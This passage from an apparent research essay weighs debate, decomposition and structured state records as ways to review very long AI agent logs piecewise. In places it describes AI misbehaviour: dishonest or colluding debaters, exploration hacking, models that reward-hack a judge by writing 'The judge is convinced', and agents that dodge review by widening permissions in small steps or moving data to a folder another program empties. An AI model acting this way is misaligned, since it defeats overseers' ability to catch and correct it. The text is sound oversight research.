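A judge can check a gate in a circuit from its two inputs, but may need much more context to check a sentence in a log. Suppose the agent writes in chunk 160, "Removed the old sessions, as agreed." The agreement is in chunk 90 and refers to the retention rules in chunk 12. Those rules cover "customer records", a term defined in a file the agent opened in chunk 3. A judge who sees only that sentence in chunk 160 can't tell whether the removal was allowed, and a dishonest debater will quote whichever part of the context helps its case.

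Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate limits the number of questions but allows longer ones, and the judge's work may grow in proportion to the length of each question. If the judge couldn't understand a question without the whole log, they would have to read all of it, and the debate would save them no work.

In practice, the debaters have to quote the context, which can quickly use up the judge's reading budget. If each passage depends on one earlier passage, a chain of eleven 500-word passages takes up 5,500 words. The table shows how much the judge has to read if each passage depends on two others.

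| Levels of context | Passages | Words, at 500 each | Words, at 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,500 | 300 |
| 2 | 7 | 3,500 | 700 |
| 3 | 15 | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 31 | 15,500 | 3,100 |
| 5 | 63 | 31,500 | 6,300 |

With 500-word passages, the judge can follow only two levels. With 100-word passages, the judge can follow four, but a shorter quotation is easier to take out of context, and the opponent may have to use words to restore what was cut.

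Some context is too spread out to quote. If the user writes "handle this the usual way", the meaning depends on how the agent handled dozens of earlier cases. One debater can quote cases where the agent asked for permission, the other can quote cases where it didn't, and the judge won't know which were typical. A random sample of earlier cases would be fairer than either debater's selection. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Llama had similar trouble naming masked characters from small chunks of a script.

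A dishonest debater can also make an ambiguous statement early on and later choose the meaning that suits it, as Barnes and Christiano found. Their remedy, the original form of cross-examination, is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so a debater that keeps changing its meaning will contradict its copy.

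Barnes and Christiano also had to deal with arguments whose claims were each true but misleading together. They added a question to every round about which answer the claims support as a whole, and the honest debater can choose to dispute that point.

The judge can use saved copies to determine what the debaters meant, but not what the user meant by "all saved data". If the user is available, the judge should ask. Otherwise the judge has to interpret the instruction, and a wrong interpretation can make the verdict wrong.

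### Errors in the judge's answers

More judges help if their errors are independent. If each judge has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of eleven is right about 92% of the time. But if nearly all the judges are wrong on the same 30% of questions, the majority is still right only about 70% of the time.

Debate can make shared errors like these worse, because the debaters choose which comparison the judge sees. Suppose judges would get 1% of the 150,000 comparisons wrong. If software picked one at random, the judge would have a 1% chance of error. A dishonest accuser can instead search the 1,500 comparisons that judges get wrong for one where they would wrongly see a broken instruction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation during training also concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

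AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of judges built from the same model, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always coincide. On one benchmark, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have.

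The style of an argument can sway human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories they hadn't read. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself.

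That figure may be too high for a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. Their result shows that judges are vulnerable to these techniques when nobody objects, but a good opponent might reduce the effect.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats the people who answer questions as one component of a larger computation, which has to give safe results even when that component is systematically wrong. UK AISI suggests assuming that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would then test whether changing that many answers could reverse the verdict and, if so, report uncertainty. For a claim that depends on every one of 150,000 comparisons,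 changing one answer is enough, so the protocol would report uncertainty about every log that looked clean.

Cho and Sun's *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (November 2026) proves that more AI checks can't always make up for fewer expert judgements. In its setting, one AI produces answers, another scores them, and an organisation releases the answers that score well without showing them to an expert. The organisation wants to be confident that at most a certain share of the released answers, say 5%, fall short of its experts' standard.

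The proof compares two situations in which the AI records look identical. In both, the first AI always gives the same answer and the second always approves it. The experts would reject slightly less than 4% of the answers in one situation and slightly more than 5% in the other. Running the AIs a million more times can't show which situation the organisation is in, so it has to ask experts. The number of judgements it needs grows at least as fast as

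(log(1/δ) + log(1/η)) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap between the two error rates, δ is the allowed chance of approving a system that makes too many errors, and η is now the allowed chance of releasing too few answers from a good one. With both chances at 5%, the inequality in Cho and Sun's proof requires about 2,350 expert judgements for a gap of one percentage point, and about 330 for a gap of 2.5 points.

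The theorem covers methods that must work for any pair of AIs. An organisation with good reason to trust the second AI's scores might need fewer judgements. The theorem also defines the experts' verdicts as correct, so it doesn't protect against mistakes the experts share.

### Debaters who do not oppose each other

Even when developers train both debaters to win, the models may not take opposite sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required each debater to keep to an assigned line of argument because they were concerned that models trained to be truthful would otherwise come to argue the same position in different words.

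Agreement between the debaters does no harm if both are honest. It is much more dangerous if both would rather hide the same fault, because the judge accepts any log that the accuser doesn't challenge.

Rewards might not prevent this, because training can only reinforce moves that a model tries. UK AISI describes exploration hacking, in which a model avoids its best moves during training so that they are never reinforced. The debate theorems are about debaters that play well, and UK AISI notes that developers need separate evidence that training has produced such debaters. Developers could plant known faults in logs and count how many the accuser reports, though a model that recognised the planted faults might report only those.

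There is some evidence that a trained opponent keeps a model more honest. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, with an AI judge giving the rewards. A model trained without an opponent learned to manipulate the judge, for example by impersonating other participants or writing "The judge is convinced". An opponent's criticism kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the first model reply to the criticism helped further. Models trained this way solved nearly as many problems as those trained with the normal judge and no reply.

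Mathematics probably suits debate better than most subjects, because an opponent can point to a wrong line and even a fairly weak judge can check it. The judge has less evidence to go on when an accusation depends on what a user meant.

### Experiments with judges who know less than the debaters

The largest recent gains for human judges are modest in absolute terms. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

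| Human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single AI that argued for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Voted in groups after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly improved accuracy, but a single adviser did not. A coin toss would be right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy is still far below the near-certainty that the theorems guarantee. AI judges did not improve consistently. Without an induced belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall was not statistically significant. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three.

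In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gain for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to about 70%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points.

In both studies, the debaters knew more than the judges but had no private text to quote from. Four older studies are closer to a piecewise review, because in some of their tasks the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't read in full. The texts were mostly stories of a few thousand words, about as long as one reader's chunk.

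Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a story. In 2023, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let human debaters argue at greater length. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI models replaced the human debaters and could quote from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. The debaters were also more useful to the judges when the researchers selected for persuasive arguments, which supports the idea that true answers are easier to defend when debaters have a text to quote.

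Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than having the judges answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

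These results suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge facts the judge lacks, as it would if the judge hadn't read the log. They don't show that debate works equally well for a text 200 times longer than a story. The older studies also used questions with known answers, so there was always a false claim for one side to attack. In a review of real logs, the accuser would first have to find out whether there was anything to attack.

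None of these experiments tests the prediction that a judge's reading grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. They measure accuracy in debates of a limited length, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the prediction as an open empirical question in February 2026. A direct test would ask the same kind of question about texts of 10,000, 100,000 and one million words, and measure how much the judge had to read to reach the same accuracy. Each tenfold increase in length should add only three or four bits to the address of a passage. In practice, the debaters' quotations will add far more to the judge's reading than the addresses will, and nobody yet knows how quickly those quotations grow with the length of the text.

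## Dividing an evaluation among many people

In a debate, one judge settles a dispute between two AIs that have read everything. An organisation can also evaluate without debaters by using decomposition, in which somebody splits a large question into smaller ones, gives them to different people or models, and combines their answers.

Paul Christiano described an idealised version of this approach in 2016. A person with limited time is given a question and can ask copies of themselves smaller questions, and the copies can do the same. He called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". To decide whether the million-word log is acceptable, the person at the top might ask one copy whether the agent kept to its budget and another whether it deleted anything it should have kept. The second copy might ask others to list the deletions, and so on until every question concerns a passage short enough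 to read. The process ends only if the questions keep getting smaller, because a question that everyone passes on unchanged is never answered.

If each copy of a person asks ten questions, each answered by another copy, and the questions go down four levels, the final answer takes 11,111 copies. Nobody can make those copies, so Christiano and others proposed training a model to take their place.

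### Iterated amplification

The method in Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, is iterated amplification. A person H works with several copies of a model X:

1. H receives a question, puts subquestions to X, and uses its replies to write an answer.
2. X learns to predict the answers that H gives with this help.
3. H starts again with the improved X.

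At first X replies at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too. If H asks ten questions each time and X learns perfectly, after five rounds X does the work of all 11,111 copies. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies, and it produces most of the training data.

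Christiano and colleagues intended the method partly for texts that are too long for H to read. Their example is a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H looks at small parts of the document and splits the question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts. In their experiments, though, X read the whole text, and only H worked without it. H therefore controls how the question is divided, but has to trust that training has made X's answers about the text correct.

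The experiments used five artificial tasks with known answers. In one, X received a list of 64 items that each pointed to another item, and had to say where a chain of up to 63 references ended. H first asked where half of the chain led, then where the other half led from there. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the right answers. X needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of answers. But H was a hand-written program in all five tasks, and Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split interesting real questions.

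### How much each person may see

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, points out that people had been mixing up two pictures of H. A high-bandwidth overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day on a question and reads as much as they can. The readers of the million-word log, who have about 23 minutes each, are high-bandwidth overseers. A low-bandwidth overseer may only see inputs from a fixed, finite list. Christiano guessed that a list of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. His guess puts the limit between 27 and 100 bits per input, or two to seven words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000.

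Showing people so little is a security measure. A long text might contain a misleading argument, a threat or some other message that turns a person against the task, and that person's answers could pass the message on to others. If each copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a tree of 11,111 copies would have a 67% chance of containing at least one that did. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano hopes that a group can break every question into pieces simpler than the simplest message that would corrupt an individual.

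If the list of inputs is short enough, someone could also test an overseer on every input in advance. At one input a minute, testing 10⁸ inputs would take about 830 working years, which is expensive but possible for a large organisation, whereas testing 10³⁰ would be impossible for anyone.

Low-bandwidth overseers may pass material to one another without looking at it, so the limit applies to how much they read, not to how much they pass on in notes. This limit still rules out most of what makes human judgement useful. A judge needed passages from three other chunks to tell whether the six-word claim "Removed the old sessions, as agreed" described an allowed removal. Saunders notes that people who see a whole task rely on knowledge they can't put into words, and that they would translate a sentence less well if they saw only small pieces of it. Low-bandwidth overseers would have to replace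 this knowledge with explicit rules. Saunders became more doubtful about the approach after realising that Christiano's optimism was mainly about the low-bandwidth version.

All the experiments with people have used something closer to the high-bandwidth version. That version protects less well against manipulative text, but an organisation could start using it today.

### One contradiction, checked two ways

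The order in which people ask and read matters as much as how they divide the text. Suppose readers have to find out whether any deletion in the million-word log broke an instruction. The log contains 30 deletions and 5,000 instructions, with 25 instructions in each chunk. Readers can restate a deletion in 15 words and an instruction in 20.

One option is the tree of 500-word summaries, with 200 readers at the bottom, then 20, then two, and a last reader who decides. Nobody has told the readers to look for deletions. Each of the first 200 can just fit their 25 instructions into 500 words if they leave out everything else. Each of the next 20 receives 250 instructions and can pass on 25, as can each of the two above them, so the last reader sees 50 of the 5,000 instructions. Only the last reader could notice the conflict between the instruction in chunk 12 and the deletion in chunk 160, because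 the two chunks are in different halves of the tree. If nobody can tell which instructions will matter, the one in chunk 12 has a 1% chance of reaching the last reader, and the deletion has to reach them as well.

A summary written before anyone knows the question is a one-way message, like Alice's in the INDEX problem, so it has to include anything that might matter later. Each of the last two summaries would need 50,000 words to be sure of keeping every instruction, which is about nine times a reader's budget. A dense code would be much shorter if every instruction were a yes-or-no entry in a list that all the readers knew, but most instructions don't have that form.

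The other option is to send questions down the tree. The last reader first asks everyone to list the deletions in their chunk, and the replies total 450 words. The last reader then sends everyone the combined list and asks for any instruction that bears on a deletion in it, including later withdrawals. The list and a chunk together are 5,450 words, which just fits the budget of 5,500. If 60 instructions are relevant, the last reader receives another 1,200 words.

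| | Summaries first | Two questions to everyone | One question per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times somebody reads a chunk | 200 | 400 | 6,200 |
| Hours spent reading chunks | 70 | 146 | about 2,200 |
| Words the last reader receives | 1,000 | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| Relevant instructions that arrive | about 1% | all 60 | all 60 |

The right-hand column shows what happens if the last reader asks for the deletions and then sends out a separate question about each. HCH encourages this because every copy gets its own small question, but each question requires all 200 readers to reread their chunks. Collecting the deletions in one list avoids nearly all of this rereading.

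### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI built a very similar tree to summarise novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the book. An average book had about 200 passages at the bottom and 20 groups above them. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some context for what it was summarising.

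People trained the model by writing example summaries and comparing pairs of summaries that the model wrote. They judged each summary only against the text or summaries that the model had received at that step, without consulting the rest of the book. This saved time, because a person took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it. Together, these took over 50 times as long as one step in the tree.

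To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the separate steps that produced them, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next. People agreed less about which new summary was better when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

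Many of the book summaries read like lists of events. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model often confused characters or attributed one character's actions to another.

Dividing the text caused some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A longer summary wouldn't have prevented this, because the model had already chosen the wrong meaning, and anyone higher in the tree who saw only the word "marriage" had no reason to question it. Quoting the original words would have given someone with more context a chance to read them correctly.

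Wu and colleagues also worry about details that become important only later, as in a mystery, and about themes built from many small hints. If resentment grows a little in each chapter, no single hint may seem worth including in a chapter summary. An agent that gave itself slightly wider permissions in each of 50 chunks would be hard to catch for the same reason.

Reports may suffer less from this than novels do. The six non-fiction books among the 40 ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh by the average rating of the model's summaries. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, far fewer than current models, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well a tree of summaries would work now. But current models would still lose details that nobody knew would matter.

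A small test in the same paper compares the two orders of asking, using questions about books and film scripts. In one version, the model wrote its summaries without knowing the question. In the other, it saw the question at every step and had to answer it or report any relevant information. The final summaries contained the right answer to 10 of 100 questions in the first version and 29 in the second. Wu and colleagues judged the answers themselves, and a substantial share of the questions seemed to be about the wrong text. The gain is still large, but the second version has the drawback shown in the table, because the model had to go through the entire book again for every question.

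### Ten minutes each

Ought, a research lab, tested whether people can do complex thinking in small pieces when each sees little of the whole, an approach it called factored cognition. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and gave people 90 seconds for each piece of a question.

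A question that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours. Participants solved only a few of the questions they tried, although Ought thought they could have solved many more with more time. The short turns also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting the amount of text going into and out of each piece, for example to 400 characters, instead of limiting time.

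In its relay experiment, people worked in a chain instead of a tree. Each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of math problems that people solve by writing programs, then left their notes and code for someone new. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 problems, about 47 hours of work, and solved four of the problems.

That is a less clear failure than it sounds, because the average problem received only seven turns, or 70 minutes, and one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Many chains probably stopped too early, and Ought adds that some players couldn't have solved these puzzles alone. The longest chain, with 41 players over nearly seven hours, is more informative. It probably failed at least in part because of one wrong line of code. Each new player inherited a program too large to check in ten minutes, so the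 bug remained to the end.

One player later recalled opening ten pages of notes that took the whole turn to read. The same player made the most progress when the notes gave a next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ought also found it useful for players to write tests for parts of the program and to spend some of their turn preparing the next player's turn.

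Solving a puzzle is harder to divide than checking a finished answer, because the players have to find the steps as well as carry them out. Ought's next large experiment was about checking.

### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked people to judge claims about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims, each with short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. The judges never saw the review. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold, given the evidence shown. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

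Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with an average of 4.2 steps each. It collected 2,722 judgements on these arguments and simpler versions of them. People who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the groups accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so they were right 69% of the time.

That figure is probably too favourable, because Ought chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the data. Under the best rule, a step passed if nearly the lowest estimate for it was above 23%. When Ought instead used the 25th-percentile estimate and required at least 50%, accuracy fell to 59%. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 55%. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Ought also could not show that arguments with subclaims worked better than arguments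 whose quotations supported the main claim directly, which scored 65%.

Results depended so much on the rule because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to be too trusting. On most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false.

With the 50% rule, the groups accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", but meant these as insults to people in their twenties. Facts that showed their real age were scattered through the review, and no short quotation conveyed them. The expert on the other side could reply only with quotations, so nobody could tell the judge that the evidence never mentioned a high school, as an accuser in a debate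 could have done in one sentence.

Ought's staff wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited arguments with this structure. An Ebert review is only about a page long, much shorter than a chunk of the log. The experiment shows that people who see a single step can catch some bad arguments, but it gives little reason to trust them to judge longer ones.

### When scores for the parts are enough

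*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) derives mathematical conditions under which people can train an AI on long outputs by judging only short pieces. The paper considers an agent whose task divides into goals, which one part of the agent chooses and other parts carry out. In the paper's example, the agent writes an essay by first choosing the arguments and then developing each one.

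Suppose the agent writes a million-word report in 200 sections of 5,000 words, and people can't reliably judge anything longer than 5,000 steps, counting each word as a step. Yan and Lipton prove that if people give numerical scores to the steps in each section, those scores are enough for the agent's average result to approach the best it could achieve with the given goals. With a standard learning method, the average shortfall after K reports shrinks roughly as 1/√K. Shortfalls from different sections add instead of multiplying.

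The proof depends on how the agent values its sections. Each step earns at most one point, so the whole report can earn at most one million. Yan and Lipton add a bonus of at least two million points for ending a section exactly where its goal requires, so the agent can't gain by writing a brilliant section that leaves later ones with nothing to build on.

Scores for the parts may not be enough if people can only say which of two attempts is better. Suppose two drafts of a section on costs are worth 8 and 6 points, and two drafts of a section on history are worth 3 and 2. People who compare drafts of the same section would give the same answers if the history drafts were worth 8 and 6 and the cost drafts 3 and 2. The agent can't learn which section to include from any number of these answers. People must then also compare choices of goals, such as two outlines of the report.

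Yan and Lipton consider two ways to compare outlines. People can judge each outline by how the agent would currently carry it out, which requires knowing how well the agent writes each section. Or they can imagine every section done perfectly, which is easier but introduces a bias. With the second method, the part of the error that depends on section comparisons shrinks with the fourth root of their number instead of the square root, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

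The theorem doesn't contradict the lower bounds on notes, because it counts only the length of a piece and not what a person has to know to score it. The score for a step may depend on the current state, which in the essay example is everything written so far. To score the deletion in chunk 160 correctly, a person has to know about the instruction in chunk 12. Yan and Lipton in effect assume that each reader already has a perfect note about the earlier text. The theorem also requires that the agent can always reach every goal, and it guarantees a result only as good as the goals. It is most useful for work whose sections have clear purposes and few hidden dependencies on each other.

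### Whether most problems factor

People who work on decomposition disagree about how often a hard problem can be split into pieces that different people can solve separately. Christiano and colleagues are optimistic because human organisations often do better than individuals. In their example, copies of a model could compare two plans for a city's public transport by separately estimating the costs, looking for risks and working out which groups of passengers each plan would serve. They add that copies of a model should be easier to organise than employees, because the copies have no careers or rivalries and can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel.

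John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that problems rarely divide well into subproblems, and compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. Wentworth observed that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, so better motives wouldn't remove the usual failures. In this view, bureaucracies do badly because coordination is difficult and few ways of dividing the work produce parts that fit together, and HCH's tree of well-meaning copies would have the same trouble.

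The relay experiment is consistent with Wentworth's argument, but it is weak evidence because most problems received so few turns. After the 2018 sessions, Ought described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and doubted that it had yet tested the hardest part.

Christiano and colleagues also require only a small improvement from combining copies. If ten copies together do 10% better than one alone, the model has something to learn from, and the next round can build on it. That is reasonable for training but much less reassuring for a review, since a group that does 10% better than a single reader may still miss the deletion.

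Reviewers don't have to work out how to divide an evaluation if someone else has already divided it. Ought's judges received arguments already split into steps, and a debater under cross-examination has to write out every step. For many properties, we also already know how to divide the check. For example, any number of people can share the work of counting something or checking a lock rule without any loss.

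Wentworth's objection applies most strongly to choosing the questions, which somebody has to do before the evaluation starts. The two-question check succeeded because the last reader thought of asking about deletions. Suppose the agent had instead moved the saved data to a folder that another program empties every night. Every reader would truthfully report no deletions, because no chunk would contain one, but the other program would still delete the data that night.

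## What an agent's records must contain for piecewise review

The reader of chunk 160 could have caught the forbidden deletion without help from other readers if the chunk had come with a list of the instructions still in force. People design the software that agents run in, so they can make it record, during the run, whatever later readers will need.

### Checking one chunk at a time

A trajectory is the record of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions over a task. We can model it as a series of states joined by actions, where each state includes everything that could affect what happens next or how a reader should judge it. An ordinary program moves between states by a fixed rule, which *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) writes as Sᵢ₊₁ = STEP(Sᵢ). An agent's next state also depends on the model's actions and on replies from users and tools, so the log must record both.

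Suppose the software writes down a state at each boundary between the 200 chunks of the million-word log. S₀ is the starting state, which everyone knows, S₁ is the state after chunk 1, and so on to S₂₀₀. Reader i gets chunk i with the states on either side of it, and answers one question:

does chunk i lead from Sᵢ₋₁ to Sᵢ, with every action in it allowed?

If all 200 readers correctly answer yes, the whole run is acceptable. S₀ is true, and reader 1 has confirmed that chunk 1 leads from S₀ to S₁, so S₁ is true. Reader 2 therefore starts from a true state and confirms S₂, and so on to the end. If some recorded state is false and the earliest false one is, for example, S₁₂, then S₁₁ is true. Chunk 12 therefore doesn't lead from S₁₁ to S₁₂, and reader 12 will answer no.

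The readers can all work at the same time, and each has to follow a chunk from only one starting state, unlike in the parallel check of the lock rule. If the agent has written a false starting state, the reader of an earlier chunk will reject it.

That protection can depend on one reader. Suppose the agent drops an instruction from the state at the end of chunk 50 and never restores it. Only reader 50 sees both a state with the instruction and a state without it. If readers overlook one such omission in 20, there is a 5% chance that reader 50 will miss it and every later reader will work from a false state.

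### When the state leaves something out

Suppose the software records only which files exist and how much money the agent has spent. The instruction in chunk 12 to keep all saved data changes neither, so reader 12 correctly confirms the state after that chunk. The deletion in chunk 160 removes some files from the list, and reader 160 correctly confirms that change. All 200 readers answer yes, even though the agent broke the instruction.

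The same failure occurs whenever two beginnings lead to the same recorded state but require different verdicts later. The deletion is a fault if chunk 12 contains the instruction and harmless if it doesn't. Readers 13 to 200 see the same chunks and states in both cases, so their answers are the same in both and wrong in one. A state is complete only if, for every possible continuation, all beginnings that lead to it require the same verdict. It therefore has to be as long as any other exact one-way note. If 20,000 independent inspection results might matter later, the state has to hold all of them.

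Sometimes the missing fact is about the agent's environment. For example, a reviewer couldn't tell from a list of every file's location that a program empties one folder every night.

Failed runs give some idea of what states should include. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had people find the earliest mistake responsible for the failure in each of 486 runs. In 400 customer-service runs, 52% of these mistakes conflicted with the task instructions and 46% with something earlier in the run, such as a tool's output. In 86 long programming runs, the figures were 73% and 24%. So a list of instructions and established facts would contain the evidence against nearly all of these mistakes. But the agents were mostly making honest mistakes, and an agent that wanted to hide something might choose a fault that such a list doesn't cover.

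### Obligations, assumptions, sources and totals

Open obligations are whatever the agent still has to do or avoid, including instructions in force, promises to the user, locks it holds and errors it has noticed but not fixed. The agent should remove an obligation from the list only if it cites the passage that ended it. If an instruction is in a chunk's starting state but not in its ending state, the reader can then look for the withdrawal and reject the chunk if there isn't one.

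Listing known errors also prevents false alarms. Qi and colleagues had three people mark every mistake in a sample of 50 failed runs, and they found 381. The agents later repaired 62% of the mistakes other than the one that caused each run to fail. A reader who sees a mistake in one chunk can't know about a repair five chunks later, but can check that the mistake is on the list at the end of the chunk. The reader of the later chunk then checks the repair and removes the mistake from the list.

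The state should also include the assumptions the agent has relied on. Suppose the agent deletes the old sessions because it assumes they don't count as saved data. The reader of chunk 160 can't tell whether this assumption is right, but can check that the ending state includes it. If the user contradicts it in chunk 190, that chunk's reader will notice. Any assumptions left at the end of the run become a list of questions for the user.

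Sun and colleagues have their coding agent record ambiguities, tool failures, changes of plan and limitations of its results. The agent must ask the user about any important unresolved ambiguity before doing work that depends on it. After at least ten tool calls or five minutes of work, it also reviews its results before reporting them. Because the agent keeps these records itself, they are more useful for catching what it forgets than what it hides.

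Each fact that the agent carries forward needs the address of the passage or tool reply it came from. A reader who has to rely on "machine 14,207 passed" can then open the original result. Without that check, a copying mistake in one state would carry into all the later ones. Cumulative totals, such as money spent or files deleted, are the easiest part of the state to pass on because each takes only about 20 bits.

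### Why not show every reader the full history

Current AI models can take in very long texts, so an organisation could give each AI reader everything that happened before its chunk instead of a state. Several measurements from 2026 suggest this works less well as runs get longer.

Qi and colleagues asked seven models to read an entire failed run and name the step with the decisive mistake. The table gives results for four of their seven sets of runs. The last column shows results for their own method, which checks one step at a time against compressed versions of the earlier steps.

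| Runs | Average number of steps | Seven models reading the whole run | Step-by-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 29 | 42–53% | 53% |
| Online shopping | 52 | 14–32% | 26% |
| Household tasks in a text game | 60 | 9–19% | 26% |
| Programming | 120 | 7–17% | 24% |

Length explains only part of the fall, because the tasks also differ in other ways and naming the exact step is harder when there are more steps to choose from. The comparison between methods is more informative. Checking step by step was barely better than the best single reading in customer service and worse in online shopping, but it was seven percentage points better in the longest runs. For distant steps, the method keeps only rough progress, the important names and any unresolved commitments, which is close to a list of open obligations. It also discards any accusation unless it can quote both the mistake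 and what the mistake contradicts. Even so, it missed three-quarters of the decisive mistakes in the programming runs.

*StepShield* (2026) measures how promptly monitors catch an agent that has started to misbehave. An AI judge scored 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps but only 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. More history helped only up to a point. The judge scored 0.52 when it saw just the current step, 0.59 when it also saw the five steps before it, and 0.55 when it saw everything before it. The differences are small and the runs very short, so this is weak evidence about a million-word log. A five-step window would also have left out the instruction in chunk 12. But if irrelevant history does distract a judge, a good state should help by keeping the old instruction and dropping the rest.

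States have a cost too, because every reader has to read one. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) writes the cost of reviewing L actions together as

C(L) = F + L × i

where F is the cost of the background the reviewer needs and i is the cost of one action. With a 500-word state, readers of 5,000-word chunks read 1.1 words for every word of the log. With 500-word chunks they read two. The paper scores reviewers by the share of bad plans they reject minus the share of good plans they reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault and is still useless. Qi and colleagues' accuracy figures come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often the models would find fault with a sound one.

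### Passing on a large state in 32 bytes

The state is often too large for anyone to read. If 5,000 instructions of 20 words each are in force, the list is 100,000 words long, twenty times the length of a chunk. But most chunks involve only a few of these entries, and cryptography lets readers check those without having the rest.

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a record of any length into a 256-bit (32-byte) digest. Anyone can compute the digest, but there is no known practical way to find two records with the same digest. Publishing the digest therefore commits the publisher to the record, since a later change to the record would produce a different digest. The fingerprints with which readers compared two contracts were shorter, but the readers had to keep a random prime secret.

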